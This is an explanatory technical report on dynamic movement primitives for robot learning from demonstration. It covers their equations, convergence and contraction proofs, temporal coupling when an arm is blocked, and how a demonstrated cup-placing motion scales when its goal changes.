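# Dynamic movement primitives and the transfer of demonstrated robot behaviour to new situations

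## Teaching a robot by demonstration

Learning from demonstration is the branch of robotics in which a person shows a robot a task instead of writing a program for it. One of its standard tools is the dynamic movement primitive (DMP), also called a dynamical movement primitive or dynamic motion primitive. A DMP stores a demonstrated motion as a set of differential equations. A few numbers in those equations set where the motion ends, how large it is and how fast it runs, and they can change while the robot is moving.

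Suppose a person guides a robot arm by hand to pick up a cup, lift it over the low edge of a tray and set it down on a coaster. The arm records the motion once. The next day the coaster is fifteen centimetres further away, or the cup starts right against the edge. Most people would expect the hand to end at the coaster, the lift to still clear the edge and the cup to stay upright. But the recording contains only a list of positions at successive moments, and infinitely many rules would reproduce that list exactly while producing different motions for every other arrangement of the table.

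### From a recording to a policy

Research arms suited to this job often have seven joints, which give them seven degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. A trajectory gives the position, and usually the velocity, of every degree of freedom at each moment of a motion. The recording of the cup task is a trajectory.

A policy is more general. It is a rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Schaal, in *Dynamic Movement Primitives*, writes it as u = π(x, α, t), where u is the command, x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, α is the set of adjustable parameters and t is time. A robot could in principle find a good policy by trial and error, but, as Schaal notes, the computation becomes intractable even with a moderate number of dimensions. This is much of the reason for starting from a demonstration.

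Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to get a policy from demonstrations. It uses supervised learning to fit the policy to pairs of observation and demonstrated action, with no further interaction. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and many vision-language-action models, the large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, learn this way. Stored motions are still used, though. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) splits a manipulation into an alignment phase, which brings the hand into position, and an interaction phase, in which the hand manipulates the object. For each phase, it compares a cloned network with a policy that retrieves a stored demonstration.

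The demonstrated distribution is the range of situations in which a task was demonstrated, together with how often each situation occurred. If the person had shown the cup task twenty times, with the coaster anywhere from 20 to 40 centimetres beyond the edge, a coaster at 30 centimetres would require interpolation and one at 60 centimetres would require extrapolation. *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, a handbook chapter, illustrates the usual approach with a chess move. The robot watches several demonstrations in which the hand starts from different places, then makes the move in a new situation.

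A single demonstration covers only one position of the cup, so any new position requires extrapolation. The arm's movement then depends on the form of the policy, because the data don't determine it.

A DMP represents a motion using an attractor, which is a state that a system approaches from surrounding states. A marble in a bowl, for example, settles at the bottom. In a DMP, a damped spring pulls the motion towards a goal, while a learned force bends the path into the demonstrated shape and fades as the motion proceeds (the next section gives the equations). For a rhythmic motion such as drumming, the attractor is a repeating cycle instead of a point.

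A DMP's equations compute a reference trajectory, which is a plan giving the desired position, velocity and acceleration at each moment. A separate controller works out the motor torques that should make the arm follow it. *Dynamical Movement Primitives* (Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2013), a review co-written by the method's originators, explains that planning and control are separated because the torque needed for a given motion depends on the arm's posture. A recorded sequence of torques would therefore produce a different motion from a different starting pose, whereas recorded positions transfer much better. Because the DMP produces only the plan, proofs about it do not guarantee how the arm will move. If the controller tracks badly or a motor is too weak, the cup may miss the coaster even though the planned trajectory ends there.

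### Why replaying the motion does not settle the question

The simplest response to a demonstration is to play it back. A common controller for this purpose computes

u = K₁(x_d(t) − x) + K₂(ẋ_d(t) − ẋ),

where x_d(t) and ẋ_d(t) are the recorded position and velocity at time t, x and ẋ are the actual ones, and K₁ and K₂ set how hard the motors correct a difference. Schaal grants that this works very well where nothing unexpected happens, as on many factory lines. But the formula is valid only close to the recorded time course. Move the coaster and the arm will set the cup down, very accurately, on bare table.

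Copying a demonstration can fail even when the task stays the same. *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997) describes an anthropomorphic arm that had to swing a pendulum upright. Mimicking the demonstrated motion was not enough. To compute a policy that worked, the robot had to learn a reward function from the demonstration and a model of the task from its own repeated attempts.

A spline is a more flexible kind of recording. It represents the motion as a chain of polynomial pieces that meet at points called nodes, and it can fit a demonstration closely. As Ijspeert and colleagues acknowledge in their 2013 review, an engineer can also stretch it to a new target, such as a new coaster, by recomputing the nodes. The drawback is that a spline doesn't include a rule for this stretching, so the engineer still has to decide, as in the cup task, whether the lift should grow with the distance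 or stay the same.

A second weakness of splines and recordings is that a clock drives them. If someone holds the arm for half a second, the plan continues without it. The 2013 review simulates this case with a point mass that follows a DMP's plan and is blocked from 0.35 to 0.9 seconds. By the time the mass was released, a plan that ignored the blockage would be far ahead of it, and the controller would respond with a "dangerously large" command. The simulated plan almost stops during the blockage and resumes afterwards, but only because the equations include extra terms that feed the tracking error back into the plan. A plain DMP would continue just as a spline does. The advantage of a DMP is that such terms fit naturally into its equations, because a variable that can slow down replaces the clock.

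The 2013 review acknowledges that other methods can match many of the individual properties of a DMP, but says DMPs are attractive because they combine these properties in one simple framework.

### From frogs to a humanoid

The idea of building movement from attractors came partly from biology. In *Convergent force fields organized in the frog's spinal cord*, Giszter, Mussa-Ivaldi and Bizzi (1993) stimulated points in the spinal cord with small currents and measured the force at the frog's clamped ankle in different leg positions. The forces converged on an equilibrium point, as if a spring were pulling the foot there. The researchers calculated paths from these force fields, which predicted how the free leg moved in 75% of trials. The strength of a field changed over time, but its pattern stayed fixed. They proposed that such patterns are movement primitives, which an animal could combine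 into more complex behaviour.

Later work supported the idea that the spinal cord produces movements by combining modules. *The neural origin of muscle synergies* (Bizzi and Cheung, 2013) reports that when experimenters stimulated two sites at once, the resulting force field matched the sum of the two separate fields in 83% of cases. It also cites evidence of similar modules in rats and cats. *An Optogenetic Demonstration of Motor Modularity in the Mammalian Spinal Cord* (Caggiano, Cheung and Bizzi, 2016) reports that most combined fields also add up this way in mice, using light instead of current. The robot method does not depend on where the coordination between muscles comes from, which researchers still dispute. Experiments on cadavers and computer models suggest that the mechanics of a limb, or the demands of a task, could make muscles appear coupled even if the nervous system controlled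 each one separately. Bizzi and Cheung reply, among other things, that in frogs the patterns persist after surgeons cut the sensory nerves from the hind limb.

A second source was the modelling of human reaching. People's arm movements have a speed profile of nearly the same shape over a wide range of distances and speeds, and one might suppose that the brain computes that profile beforehand. Bullock and Grossberg (1988), in *Neural Dynamics of Planned Arm Movements*, showed that it need not. Their model has two inputs, a target position T and a separate "GO" signal G that sets the overall speed. At every moment it takes the difference between T and the present position P, multiplies it by G, and adds the result to P bit by bit. In its simplest form this is

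dP/dt = G(T − P).

The model stores no trajectory. Muscles with further to go contract faster, so they all finish together, and a larger G speeds up the whole movement without changing its target. A DMP also keeps target and speed separate. However, a point attractor alone produces only simple reaches, so it cannot produce a movement that goes up and over the edge of a tray.

In *Learning Attractor Landscapes for Learning Motor Primitives*, Ijspeert, Nakanishi and Schaal (2002) added a learned term that shapes the path and fades out before the end, so the movement could follow a demonstration and still finish at the point set by the attractor. They tested the method on a hydraulic humanoid robot 1.9 metres tall with 30 degrees of freedom. Its hip was fixed, so it did not have to balance. A person performed the movements in a suit that measured joint angles, and the researchers fitted one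 DMP to each joint.

For drumming, the researchers recorded six joints in each arm. They could then change the learned beat while it was running. Plots for the right elbow show the oscillation adjusting smoothly each time they doubled the amplitude, halved the period or shifted the midpoint for four seconds. Schaal describes another demonstration in which the robot kept up an eight-beat rhythm with both arms and struck a cymbal with its left arm on beats three, five and seven.

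The tennis experiment is closer to the cup task. The robot learned a forehand and a backhand from a human player. Two cameras then located the ball in a new position, a separate program converted that position into joint angles, and each joint's DMP received its angle as the new goal. Ijspeert and colleagues reported that the modified swings reached the ball and looked much like the original when the new positions were "not too distant" from the old one. They did not report the number of hits and misses or the distance at which the method fails. The experiment is good evidence that the method runs on a real and complicated robot, but it provides little evidence about the limits of transfer.

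A companion paper from the same group, *Movement Imitation with Nonlinear Dynamical Systems in Humanoid Robots*, is more informative about limits. Ijspeert, Nakanishi and Schaal recorded a person reaching for 25 points on a vertical grid, 20 centimetres apart. They fitted DMPs to the reaches towards five of the points, changed only the goal, and compared the predicted joint velocities with the person's own in reaches to the other points. The predictions were best for nearby targets, and clearly better for targets above or below the original than for those to its left or right, because the person's shoulder moved in a qualitatively different way on the two sides. They concluded that left and right reaches require different primitives. This mismatch does not refute DMPs, which they did not offer as an explanation of human movement, but it does suggest that one stored motion transfers much better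 in some directions than in others, and that distance alone is a poor guide to how well it will transfer.

*Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi, 2026) surveys more than 700 papers from nearly three decades of work on movement primitives of all kinds. *Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics*, by Saveriano, Abu-Dakka and colleagues, reports that a Scopus search for "Dynamic Movement Primitive" returned 1,223 papers in November 2020. It calls DMPs the de facto first method that newcomers to imitation learning use on their robots.

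One of those applications closely resembles the tray task. In *Learning and Generalization of Motor Skills by Learning from Demonstration*, Pastor, Hoffmann and colleagues built a library of recorded movements with labels such as grasping, placing and releasing, and adapted each one by changing its start and goal. In one experiment, which the 2013 review also describes, an arm with seven degrees of freedom learned to place a cup on a coaster. When the coaster moved to the right after the arm had set off, the goal in the equations changed with it, and the arm followed without stopping to replan.

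### What it would take to trust the copy

Reaching a coaster that has moved is impressive, but the person who gave the demonstration wanted more than that. One can trust a copied motion in a new situation if five things are true of it:

1. **The motion ends at its goal.** When the coaster's new position goes in as the goal, the planned motion comes to rest there and nowhere else.
2. **Its changes are known in advance.** Before the arm moves, someone can say how the path will differ when the goal, the size or the speed changes, including whether the lift will grow, shrink or stay the same.
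3. **It still does the task.** The cup clears the edge and arrives upright. A faithfully scaled copy of the original path can fail here, if the scaling brings the lift down below the edge.
4. **It is executable and harmless.** The joints can reach every position on the path at the required speed, and the arm does not hit a person on the way or press the cup down hard enough to break it.
5. **Its goal and primitive were rightly chosen.** The camera found the coaster and not a saucer that resembles it, and the stored motion is the one for placing a cup, not for pouring it out.

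This arrangement is the report's own and does not come from the works named above. It applies equally to DMPs and to neural networks trained by behaviour cloning. A network might meet a condition because its demonstrations are broad enough, whereas a DMP relies on its equations, and the comparison between them is still open.

We need the first two conditions to work out beforehand, from what is known about the motion, whether the third and fourth will hold in a situation nobody has tried yet. The only other way to find out is to run the robot, which is no use when a failure would hurt someone. For a single trial in which the cup arrives safely, it doesn't matter whether anyone could have predicted the path.

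## The equations of a movement primitive and why the motion ends at its goal

Measurements for the cup task make the equations easier to follow. All heights are measured from the tabletop. The cup starts at 0.10 m, rises to 0.25 m and comes to rest on the coaster at 0.12 m, moving 0.40 m sideways in 1 s. It is highest at 0.5 s, when its vertical velocity is zero and its vertical acceleration is −3 m/s².

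The equations below define the original DMP, as Ijspeert and colleagues wrote them in their 2013 review. They describe one coordinate at a time, written y, which here is usually the height of the cup.

### A spring that stops without overshooting

The starting point is one of the simplest systems that comes to rest at a chosen place, a spring with a damper:

τ²ÿ = α_z(β_z(g − y) − τẏ) + f

Here y is the position, ẏ the velocity, ÿ the acceleration and g the goal. The learned force f, or forcing term, is set to zero for now. The product α_zβ_z acts as the stiffness of the spring, which pulls harder the farther y is from g. The term −α_zτẏ is the damper, which resists motion in proportion to its speed. The time constant τ stretches or compresses the whole motion in time and equals 1 for the cup.

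With too little damping, the cup would sink past 0.12 m and knock into the coaster. With too much, it would creep towards it. The boundary between the two is critical damping, which gives the quickest approach without overshoot from rest. To find it, suppose that the distance to the goal changes as e^(rt). The equation then requires

τ²r² + α_zτr + α_zβ_z = 0,

and the two roots coincide when β_z = α_z/4. The 2013 review sets α_z to 25 and β_z to 6.25, and *DROM* (2026), a language-guided framework for robot manipulation, still uses the same pair. With these values both roots are −12.5, and a motion that starts from rest at y₀ follows

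y(t) = g − (g − y₀)(1 + 12.5t)e^(−12.5t).

After half a second, 1.4% of the original distance remains. The sideways coordinate follows the same formula, so the spring alone would take the cup in a straight line from start to goal, never rising above 0.12 m.

### A phase in place of the clock

Something has to tell the forcing term how far the motion has got. Instead of a clock, a DMP uses a second equation:

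τẋ = −α_x x, with x = 1 at the start.

The variable x is the phase. If nothing disturbs it, it decays as e^(−α_x t/τ), with a default rate α_x of 25/3. For the cup, x falls to 0.125 after a quarter of a second, 0.0155 at the top of the lift and 0.00024 at the end of the demonstrated second. The primitive's equations do not contain time explicitly, so anything that slows x also slows the unfolding of the shape.

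A robot needs one spring for each coordinate or joint, but all the springs can use the same phase. Ijspeert and colleagues considered but rejected giving every joint its own complete set of equations, because the copies could fall out of sync and a disturbance to one joint would spoil its coordination with the others. If the cup's sideways motion lagged while its height stayed on schedule, for example, the cup would come down before it had passed the edge of the tray. The review also mentions an intermediate arrangement for humanoid robots, with one phase per limb and adjustable links between the phases.

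### A force made of bumps

The forcing term gives the motion its shape:

f(x) = [Σᵢ Ψᵢ(x)wᵢ / Σᵢ Ψᵢ(x)] · x · (g − y₀), where Ψᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − cᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²)).

Each Ψᵢ is a Gaussian bump centred at cᵢ, with its width set by σᵢ. As the phase decays from 1 towards 0, it passes the bumps one after another. The fraction in brackets is an average of the weights wᵢ that favours those whose bumps are nearest the current phase, so each weight shapes a short stretch of the motion. Designers usually space the centres evenly in time, which crowds them near x = 0. The number of bumps depends on how much detail the motion has. An example in the 2013 review uses 20, and *DROM* uses 200.

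The force is this average multiplied by the phase x and the difference g − y₀. The phase makes the force fade, and the difference scales it with the distance between start and goal. This scaling matters a great deal once the goal changes, as the next section describes.

One can also picture the forcing term as moving the far end of the spring. Dividing f by the stiffness gives a virtual target,

u = g + f/(α_zβ_z),

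and the spring pulls towards u instead of g. If the cup starts at rest with no acceleration, u must start at 0.10 m, exactly where the cup is. At the top of the lift u is at 0.231 m, slightly below the cup, and the spring is already drawing the cup down. By the end u has settled at 0.12 m.

### Fitting the weights to one demonstration

The first values to set are those that describe the whole motion. The goal g is the last recorded position, and y₀ is the first. The duration is harder to determine because people hesitate before and after they move. Ijspeert and colleagues suggest keeping the part of the recording in which the speed exceeds 2% of its maximum, and setting τ to 1.05 times the length of that part to make up for the movement cut off at each end. The cup's recording has no pauses at its start or end, so τ stays at 1.

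The next step is to find the force that would have produced the demonstration. Rearranging the spring equation gives it at every recorded moment:

f_target = τ²ÿ_demo − α_z(β_z(g − y_demo) − τẏ_demo).

At the top of the lift, the required forcing term is −3 − 25 × 6.25 × (0.12 − 0.25), or about 17.3. It makes up the difference between the downward acceleration of 20.3 m/s² that the spring alone would produce and the cup's downward acceleration of only 3 m/s² in the demonstration.

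Locally weighted regression then finds the weights. For each bump it chooses the wᵢ that minimises

Jᵢ = Σₜ Ψᵢ(xₜ)(f_target(t) − wᵢξₜ)², where ξₜ = xₜ(g − y₀).

The factor Ψᵢ makes errors count only near that bump. The minimum has an explicit formula,

wᵢ = Σₜ Ψᵢξₜf_target(t) / Σₜ Ψᵢξₜ²,

so the computer needs one pass through the data and no iterative training. Each bump gets its weight independently of the others, and a change near the end of the demonstration hardly affects the weights near the beginning. The drawback is that the robot will use a blend of the bumps, while the regression fitted them one by one. Saveriano and colleagues also write the problem as a single linear system for all the weights together, and they note that in principle any regression method will do.

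For the cup, the weights are startling. Suppose that only one bump is active at the top of the lift. The phase there is 0.0155 and the goal is only 0.02 m above the start, so

w ≈ 17.3 / (0.0155 × 0.02) ≈ 56,000.

At the start of the same motion, the required weight is only about −156. The decay of the phase accounts for part of the difference. An exponential phase becomes so small late in a motion that the fit has to compensate with large weights, which Saveriano and colleagues describe as its main drawback. One alternative in their survey is a phase that falls linearly and reaches zero exactly when the motion should end. This phase would be 0.5 at the top of the lift, and the weight would drop to about 1,700. Another alternative follows an S-shaped curve, but its equation contains clock time, which defeats part of the purpose of using a phase.

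The rest of the excess comes from the short distance between start and goal, only 0.02 m. A coordinate that travelled 0.40 m would need a weight of only about 2,800 for the same force at the same phase. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that a start and goal close together limit what the forcing term can do. If the coaster were at exactly 0.10 m, the factor g − y₀ would be zero and no weight could lift the cup. The original equations assume that the start and goal differ.

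### Proof that the motion ends at the goal

Suppose the goal and the weights stay fixed, and let W be the size of the largest weight. We need to show that the force stays bounded, that it dies away, and that the spring then brings the motion to g.

*The force is bounded.* The bracketed fraction in the forcing term is an average with positive coefficients, so its size cannot exceed W. Therefore

|f| ≤ W|g − y₀|x,

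and x is never more than 1.

The force fades because the phase decays exponentially, whatever the weights are. With the default rate, the bound on the force shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.12 s.

*The spring takes the motion to g.* A brief push on a critically damped spring displaces it by an amount that rises, then dies away, and never changes sign. The worst possible forcing term therefore pushes in one direction throughout, as hard as the bound permits. Adding up the effects of all those pushes gives, for τ = 1,

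|y(t) − g| ≤ |y₀ − g|(1 + 12.5t)e^(−12.5t) + W|g − y₀| ∫₀ᵗ (t − s)e^(−12.5(t − s))e^(−25s/3) ds.

The first term is the spring's return from the starting point, and the second is the most the forcing term can add. Both tend to zero, so y tends to g. The plan also cannot come to rest anywhere else. The phase stops changing only at x = 0 and the position only at zero velocity, and the spring equation then gives y = g.

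Ijspeert and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument, treating the spring and damper as a filter that smooths the virtual target u. A bounded input to such a filter gives a bounded output, and since u settles at g, so does y. *Demonstration-Based Robotic Feeding Using Dynamic Movement Primitives* (2026) uses the same reasoning for a feeding robot, with six coordinates describing the position and orientation of its tool.

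Another way to see the convergence is to solve the equations. A computer normally advances them in small steps, each a thousandth of a second long in the 2013 review. But with the start and goal fixed, the weights enter the equation linearly, so a formula for the whole trajectory exists. *Movement Primitive Diffusion* (2023) uses a later version of the method in which

y(t) = c₁y₁(t) + c₂y₂(t) + Φ(t)ᵀw.

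The functions y₁ and y₂ describe the two ways the spring can move without a force, and both die out. The constants c₁ and c₂ come from the starting conditions. The vector w contains the weights and the goal, and Φ(t) contains functions that a computer works out once and reuses for every trajectory. After y₁ and y₂ die out, only the part that leads to the goal remains.

The proof does not depend on the demonstration. A DMP with random weights would also end at the coaster, after wandering on the way. The design of the equations guarantees the end point without any data, so reaching it is not evidence that the robot has learned the task.

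The bound also shows that the proof guarantees little about the path. The table applies the bound to the height of the cup, assuming no weight is larger than 56,000.

| Time | Phase | Largest distance from the goal height that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0.125 | 2.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.0155 | 0.61 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.0019 | 0.10 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.00024 | 14 mm |
| 1.5 s | 0.000004 | 0.2 mm |

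The allowed distance peaks at about 2.5 m, for a lift of 15 cm. The fitted motion stays well within that distance because it follows the demonstration closely, but we know this from computing the trajectory, not from the convergence proof. The last two rows are more useful because they give a time for the arrival. They are slightly optimistic, since an exponential phase tends to need even larger weights after the top of the lift, and larger weights would loosen the bound in proportion.

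### What contraction adds

Perk and Slotine, in *Motion Primitives for Robotic Flight Control*, gave a different proof of convergence using contraction theory, which compares two trajectories of a system instead of one trajectory with a goal. A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially.

Take two runs of the same DMP, with the same settings for g and y₀, and suppose that they differ slightly in phase, position and velocity. Let δ₁ be the difference in phase and δ₂ the difference in the state of the spring. The two differences obey

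dδ₁/dt = F₁₁δ₁
dδ₂/dt = F₂₁δ₁ + F₂₂δ₂.

The first equation does not contain δ₂ because the spring does not affect the phase. F₁₁ is −α_x/τ, so the difference in phase decays to zero. F₂₂ describes the damped spring without its forcing term, which is also contracting in suitable coordinates. F₂₁ measures how steeply the force changes with the phase, and it is bounded because the bumps are smooth and the weights finite. The input to the difference between the springs therefore decays to zero, and so does that difference. Resting at the goal with x = 0 is one of the possible trajectories, so every other trajectory converges to it.

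Perk and Slotine worked with an older version of the equations, in which the force entered the velocity equation and the phase had a velocity of its own. Wensing and Slotine (2016), in *Sparse Control for Dynamic Movement Primitives*, extended the argument to the present version, together with a filter on the goal,

ġ = α_g(g_ext − g),

where g_ext is the goal supplied from outside. The filter has a practical purpose. If a camera reports that the coaster has jumped 15 cm, the spring's acceleration would otherwise jump by 23 m/s² in an instant. Their theorem treats the filter, the phase and the spring as a chain. If each link contracts while the links before it stay fixed, the whole chain contracts.

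Both proofs show where the cup ends up, but the second also covers interruptions. Suppose that a fault shifts the computed height by 3 cm halfway through the motion without changing the phase. The difference between the shifted and unshifted runs then behaves like a free spring returning to rest, and half a second later it is 0.4 mm. Persistent disturbances do more harm, but their effect stays bounded. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021), a tutorial, derives such bounds for chains of systems like this one, provided that the link between the systems is bounded. In the cup's equations, a constant error of 1 m/s² in the acceleration would shift the resting height by 6.4 mm.

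Parallel combinations of contracting systems also contract, so the result extends to an arm with many joints and one shared phase. It does not extend unchanged to rhythmic motions such as drumming, because two runs that start half a beat apart can stay half a beat apart forever. Wensing and Slotine therefore use a weaker property for rhythmic DMPs, which requires all runs to approach the same cycle but allows them to remain at different points along it.

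### Where the guarantee stops

The proofs assume that the goal eventually stops moving. If the coaster keeps sliding at a steady speed v, the spring equation implies that, once the forcing term has faded, the planned motion trails it by a constant distance of τv/β_z. At 10 cm per second, the cup would trail the coaster by 1.6 cm, about enough to set the cup down half off the edge of a small coaster. The lag disappears when the coaster stops.

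The weights also have to be finite. A weight as large as 56,000 is acceptable, and the weights are finite for any demonstration whose start and goal heights differ. If the two heights are equal, the regression formula divides zero by zero and gives no weights.

The cup also has to arrive upright, and orientation is less straightforward to handle than position. Rotations don't form a flat space as positions do, because turning far enough in one direction leads back to the start. Saveriano and colleagues note that describing orientation without singularities, where the description breaks down, takes more numbers than there are degrees of freedom. Their survey covers DMPs that use unit quaternions, which are sets of four numbers whose squares sum to one, and reports proofs that these DMPs converge to the target orientation.

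Convergence cannot be strictly global for orientations if the feedback law is continuous. *Temporally Coupled Dynamical Movement Primitives in Cartesian Space* (Karlsson, Robertsson and Johansson, 2019) recalls a theorem that no such law can make a single orientation attract every other one, and shows that excluding one point from the set of unit quaternions is enough to remove the topological obstacle. The exclusion matters little for a cup that stays within a few degrees of upright, but it could matter for a tool that turns upside down.

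The most important limit of these results is that they all concern the reference trajectory. Perk and Slotine recorded a person flying a small laboratory helicopter over an obstacle, split the flight at its highest point into two DMPs, changed the goals and joined the two motions together. The helicopter could pitch, roll and travel around a vertical axis. It followed the plan almost perfectly in pitch and travel, which the controller tracked. The equations for roll converged just as surely, but the helicopter's actual roll departed somewhat from the plan and oscillated at the end because the controller did not track it.

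A robot can also fall behind when the plan requires more speed or acceleration than the robot can produce. The spring equation sets no maximum for either. *Temporal Coupling of Dynamical Movement Primitives for Constrained Velocities and Accelerations* (2021) notes that this omission can lead to poor tracking, and proposes slowing the plan before it reaches a limit.

### When something blocks the robot

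The blocked mass in the 2013 review's simulation shows the difference between plan and robot most clearly. It follows a DMP's position y and velocity ẏ through the controller

ÿₐ = k_p(y − yₐ) + k_v(ẏ − ẏₐ),

where yₐ is the actual position of the mass, k_p is 1000 and k_v is 125. If the plan ignored the blockage, the controller would turn the whole gap between y and yₐ into a command on release. With these gains, every tenth of a unit of distance adds 100 units to the commanded acceleration.

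The remedy that Ijspeert and colleagues used feeds the gap back into the plan:

ė = α_e(yₐ − y − e)
C_t = k_t e
τ = 1 + k_c e².

e is a smoothed copy of the tracking error. With α_e at 5, it lags the true error by about a fifth of a second, so the plan continues briefly before it reacts. The term C_t, with k_t at 1000, enters the spring equation and pulls the plan back towards the stationary mass. The last line has the largest role in halting the plan. Since k_c is 10,000, an error of 0.01 doubles τ and halves the plan's speed, and an error of 0.1 makes the plan about a hundred times slower. The phase and spring equations both contain τ, so they slow down together. After the mass is released, e shrinks, τ returns to 1, and the mass follows the dip in the path that it had not reached when it was blocked.

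It matters that the spring slows down as well as the phase. Saveriano and colleagues give an older formula that slows only the phase:

τẋ = −α_x x / (1 + α_yx|ỹ − y|),

where |ỹ − y| is the tracking error and α_yx sets how strongly it acts. Suppose that someone stops the cup at the top of its lift and the phase freezes. The forcing term then freezes too, but the spring keeps moving towards its virtual target, and the planned height sinks from 0.25 m to 0.231 m. That is harmless here. On a path with sharper turns, the plan could drift further from the demonstrated shape.

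The simulation assumed a mass that responds instantly to any command. *On Motion Control and Machine Learning for Robotic Assembly* (2019) repeats the test under more realistic conditions, and the original remedy fails. Even with slowing, the controller commanded accelerations far too large for a real robot, since a position error of 10 cm produces a command of 100 m/s², about ten times gravity. Its delay margin, the longest control-loop delay at which the system stays stable, was 12 ms, the same as the actual delay on the researchers' robot. When the simulation included that delay and some sensor noise, the system became unstable even before any disturbance.

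Weaker gains alone did not solve the problem. The robot then trailed the plan slightly even in normal operation, the coupling read this as an obstruction, and everything slowed down. The solution was to send the plan's own acceleration to the robot along with the corrections:

ÿ_r = k_p(y_c − yₐ) + k_v(ẏ_c − ẏₐ) + ÿ_c,

where ÿ_r is the commanded acceleration and y_c is the plan with slowing included. The robot now receives the right command even when the error is zero, so gains of 25 and 10 are enough. The delay margin rises to 130 ms. The new version also drops C_t and corrects an oversight in the old formula for τ, which returned to 1 after every disturbance whatever duration the user had chosen.

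The researchers tested this on a two-armed industrial robot placing stop buttons into their cases. In one series, a person pushed the arm off its path twice. In the other, a worker noticed that a button lacked its gasket, stopped the arm, lifted it to a comfortable height, fitted the gasket and let go. Each series had 50 trials, and the arm recovered as intended with moderate commanded accelerations. These are good results for the mechanism, though they come from one robot and two closely related tasks.

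The original proof of convergence assumes that the phase decays at a fixed rate. Slowing the plan makes that rate depend on the robot, so some robot motions might keep the force from ever fading. Karlsson, Robertsson and Johansson (2018), in *Convergence of Dynamical Movement Primitives with Temporal Coupling*, proved that the combined system still converges to the goal exponentially from any starting state. In 2019 they extended the controller to orientation and tested it with 100 pushes on an arm at rest and 20 disturbed runs of two tasks, and the arm recovered every time. These experiments suggest that orientation also converges exponentially, but the paper does not prove it.

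These results bring the guarantee closer to the physical robot because they include the controller and the robot's response. However, they idealise that response by assuming that the arm accelerates exactly as commanded, which Karlsson and colleagues consider reasonable for moderate accelerations that don't change too fast. No theorem of this kind can guarantee that the arm reaches its goal if the person never lets go of it.

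The first of the five conditions requires only that the planned motion come to rest at the goal and nowhere else. After a single demonstration, a DMP satisfies this condition for any fixed goal, including goals far outside anything the person demonstrated. A policy that learns its end point from examples would need some other argument to justify the same confidence. Systems that react directly to the robot's state can have such a guarantee, but it has to be built in differently. The DMP's plan also converges to a goal that is wrong. If the camera misjudges the coaster's height and gives a goal of −0.05 m, the plan will converge smoothly and exponentially to a point five centimetres below the surface of the table.

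## How the motion changes when the goal, size or speed changes

Suppose the coaster now lies on a thick book, so the cup has to come to rest at 0.20 m instead of 0.12 m. The planned motion will end there, but the second condition also requires that someone can calculate, before the arm moves, how high the cup will rise on the way. For the original DMP, a short calculation gives the exact height.

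### A law for size and a law for speed

A motion is invariant under a change of goal, size or speed if one known transformation turns the old motion into the new one. To find the transformation for a DMP, write d = y − y₀ for the displacement from the start and G = g − y₀ for the distance from start to goal. The spring equation becomes

τ²d̈ = α_z(β_z(G − d) − τḋ) + w̄(x)·x·G,

where w̄(x) is the weighted average of the learned weights at phase x. Each term contains exactly one factor of d, of one of its derivatives, or of G. If G becomes kG, the displacement kd satisfies the new equation, because k multiplies every term and cancels. It also starts at rest from zero, as d does, and the equation has only one such solution. Therefore

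y_new(t) = y₀ + k(y(t) − y₀), with k = (g_new − y₀)/(g − y₀).

Multiplying G, the goal position minus the start position, by k scales the whole displacement by k, including every bump and dip, without changing the weights. If the start and the goal both move by the same amount, G does not change and the path moves with them.

Time enters the solution only through t/τ, so the motion has the form y(t) = Y(t/τ). Differentiating gives a velocity of Y′/τ and an acceleration of Y″/τ². Halving the duration therefore doubles the velocity and quadruples the acceleration, while the path stays the same. At the top of its lift, the cup would accelerate downwards at 12 m/s² instead of 3. This is faster than free fall, so any coffee in the cup would separate from it. A motion that is k times as large and takes c times as long has k/c² times the acceleration.

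Ijspeert and colleagues put the property in more general terms. They call two systems topologically equivalent if a continuous map with a continuous inverse carries the states of one into the states of the other, and they show that multiplying position and velocity by k is such a map. Equivalence alone guarantees little about a path's shape, since a continuous map can bend the path a great deal, so the useful part is the formula for the map. Saveriano and colleagues state the result only for positive k, and the cup example will show why that restriction matters.

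In the standard illustration, Ijspeert and colleagues recorded a cursive "a" on a digitising tablet, fitted a DMP with two coordinates, and moved the end point. With the factor g − y₀ in the forcing term, even a distant end point produced a larger "a" of the same shape. Without the factor, a small shift of the end point still gave a reasonable "a", but a large shift gave something close to a "u".

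The shape of the "u" follows from the equations. Without the factor, the forcing term stays the same size whatever the goal is, so the new path equals the old path plus the motion of a plain spring from the old goal to the new one. This long, smooth motion stretches out the letter's curves, which keep their original size. With the factor, the letter scales uniformly only if k is the same for both coordinates, which requires the new end point to lie on the line from the start through the old one.

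Because the weights do not depend on size, they can also help recognise a motion. In a small test, Ijspeert and colleagues fitted DMPs to 130 handwritten characters, five examples of each letter in an alphabet for handheld computers, and gave each one the label of the character whose weights correlated best with its own. This method was correct for 87% of the characters, against 79% for dynamic time warping, a standard way to match curves that unfold at different speeds. When they enlarged the same examples by factors between 1 and 2, the accuracy of DMPs hardly changed, while that of time warping fell to 25%.

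### Why the cup is a hard case

In the cup task the start and the goal are at nearly the same height, so G is only 0.02 m while the lift is 0.15 m. The law then gives

peak height = 0.10 + 7.5(g_new − 0.10).

With the coaster on the book, k is 5 and the cup rises to 0.85 m. Raising the coaster by 8 cm therefore raises the peak by 60 cm, an over-amplification that nobody who watched the demonstration would expect.

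If the coaster is at 0.10 m, k is zero and so is the lift. The cup moves sideways at a constant height, straight into the edge of the tray. If the coaster is at 0.08 m, k is −1 and the lift becomes a dip of the same size. The plan takes the cup to −0.05 m, five centimetres below the tabletop, before bringing it up to the goal.

Pastor and colleagues met these problems in their experiments. They wrote that the original equations are unsuitable for adapting a placing movement on a table to new goals, because the movement starts and ends at about the same height. The sensitivity also magnifies the effect of measurement errors. Their stereo cameras located objects with a standard deviation of 1 mm in each direction. In the cup task, an error of 1 mm in the coaster's height would move the peak by 7.5 mm.

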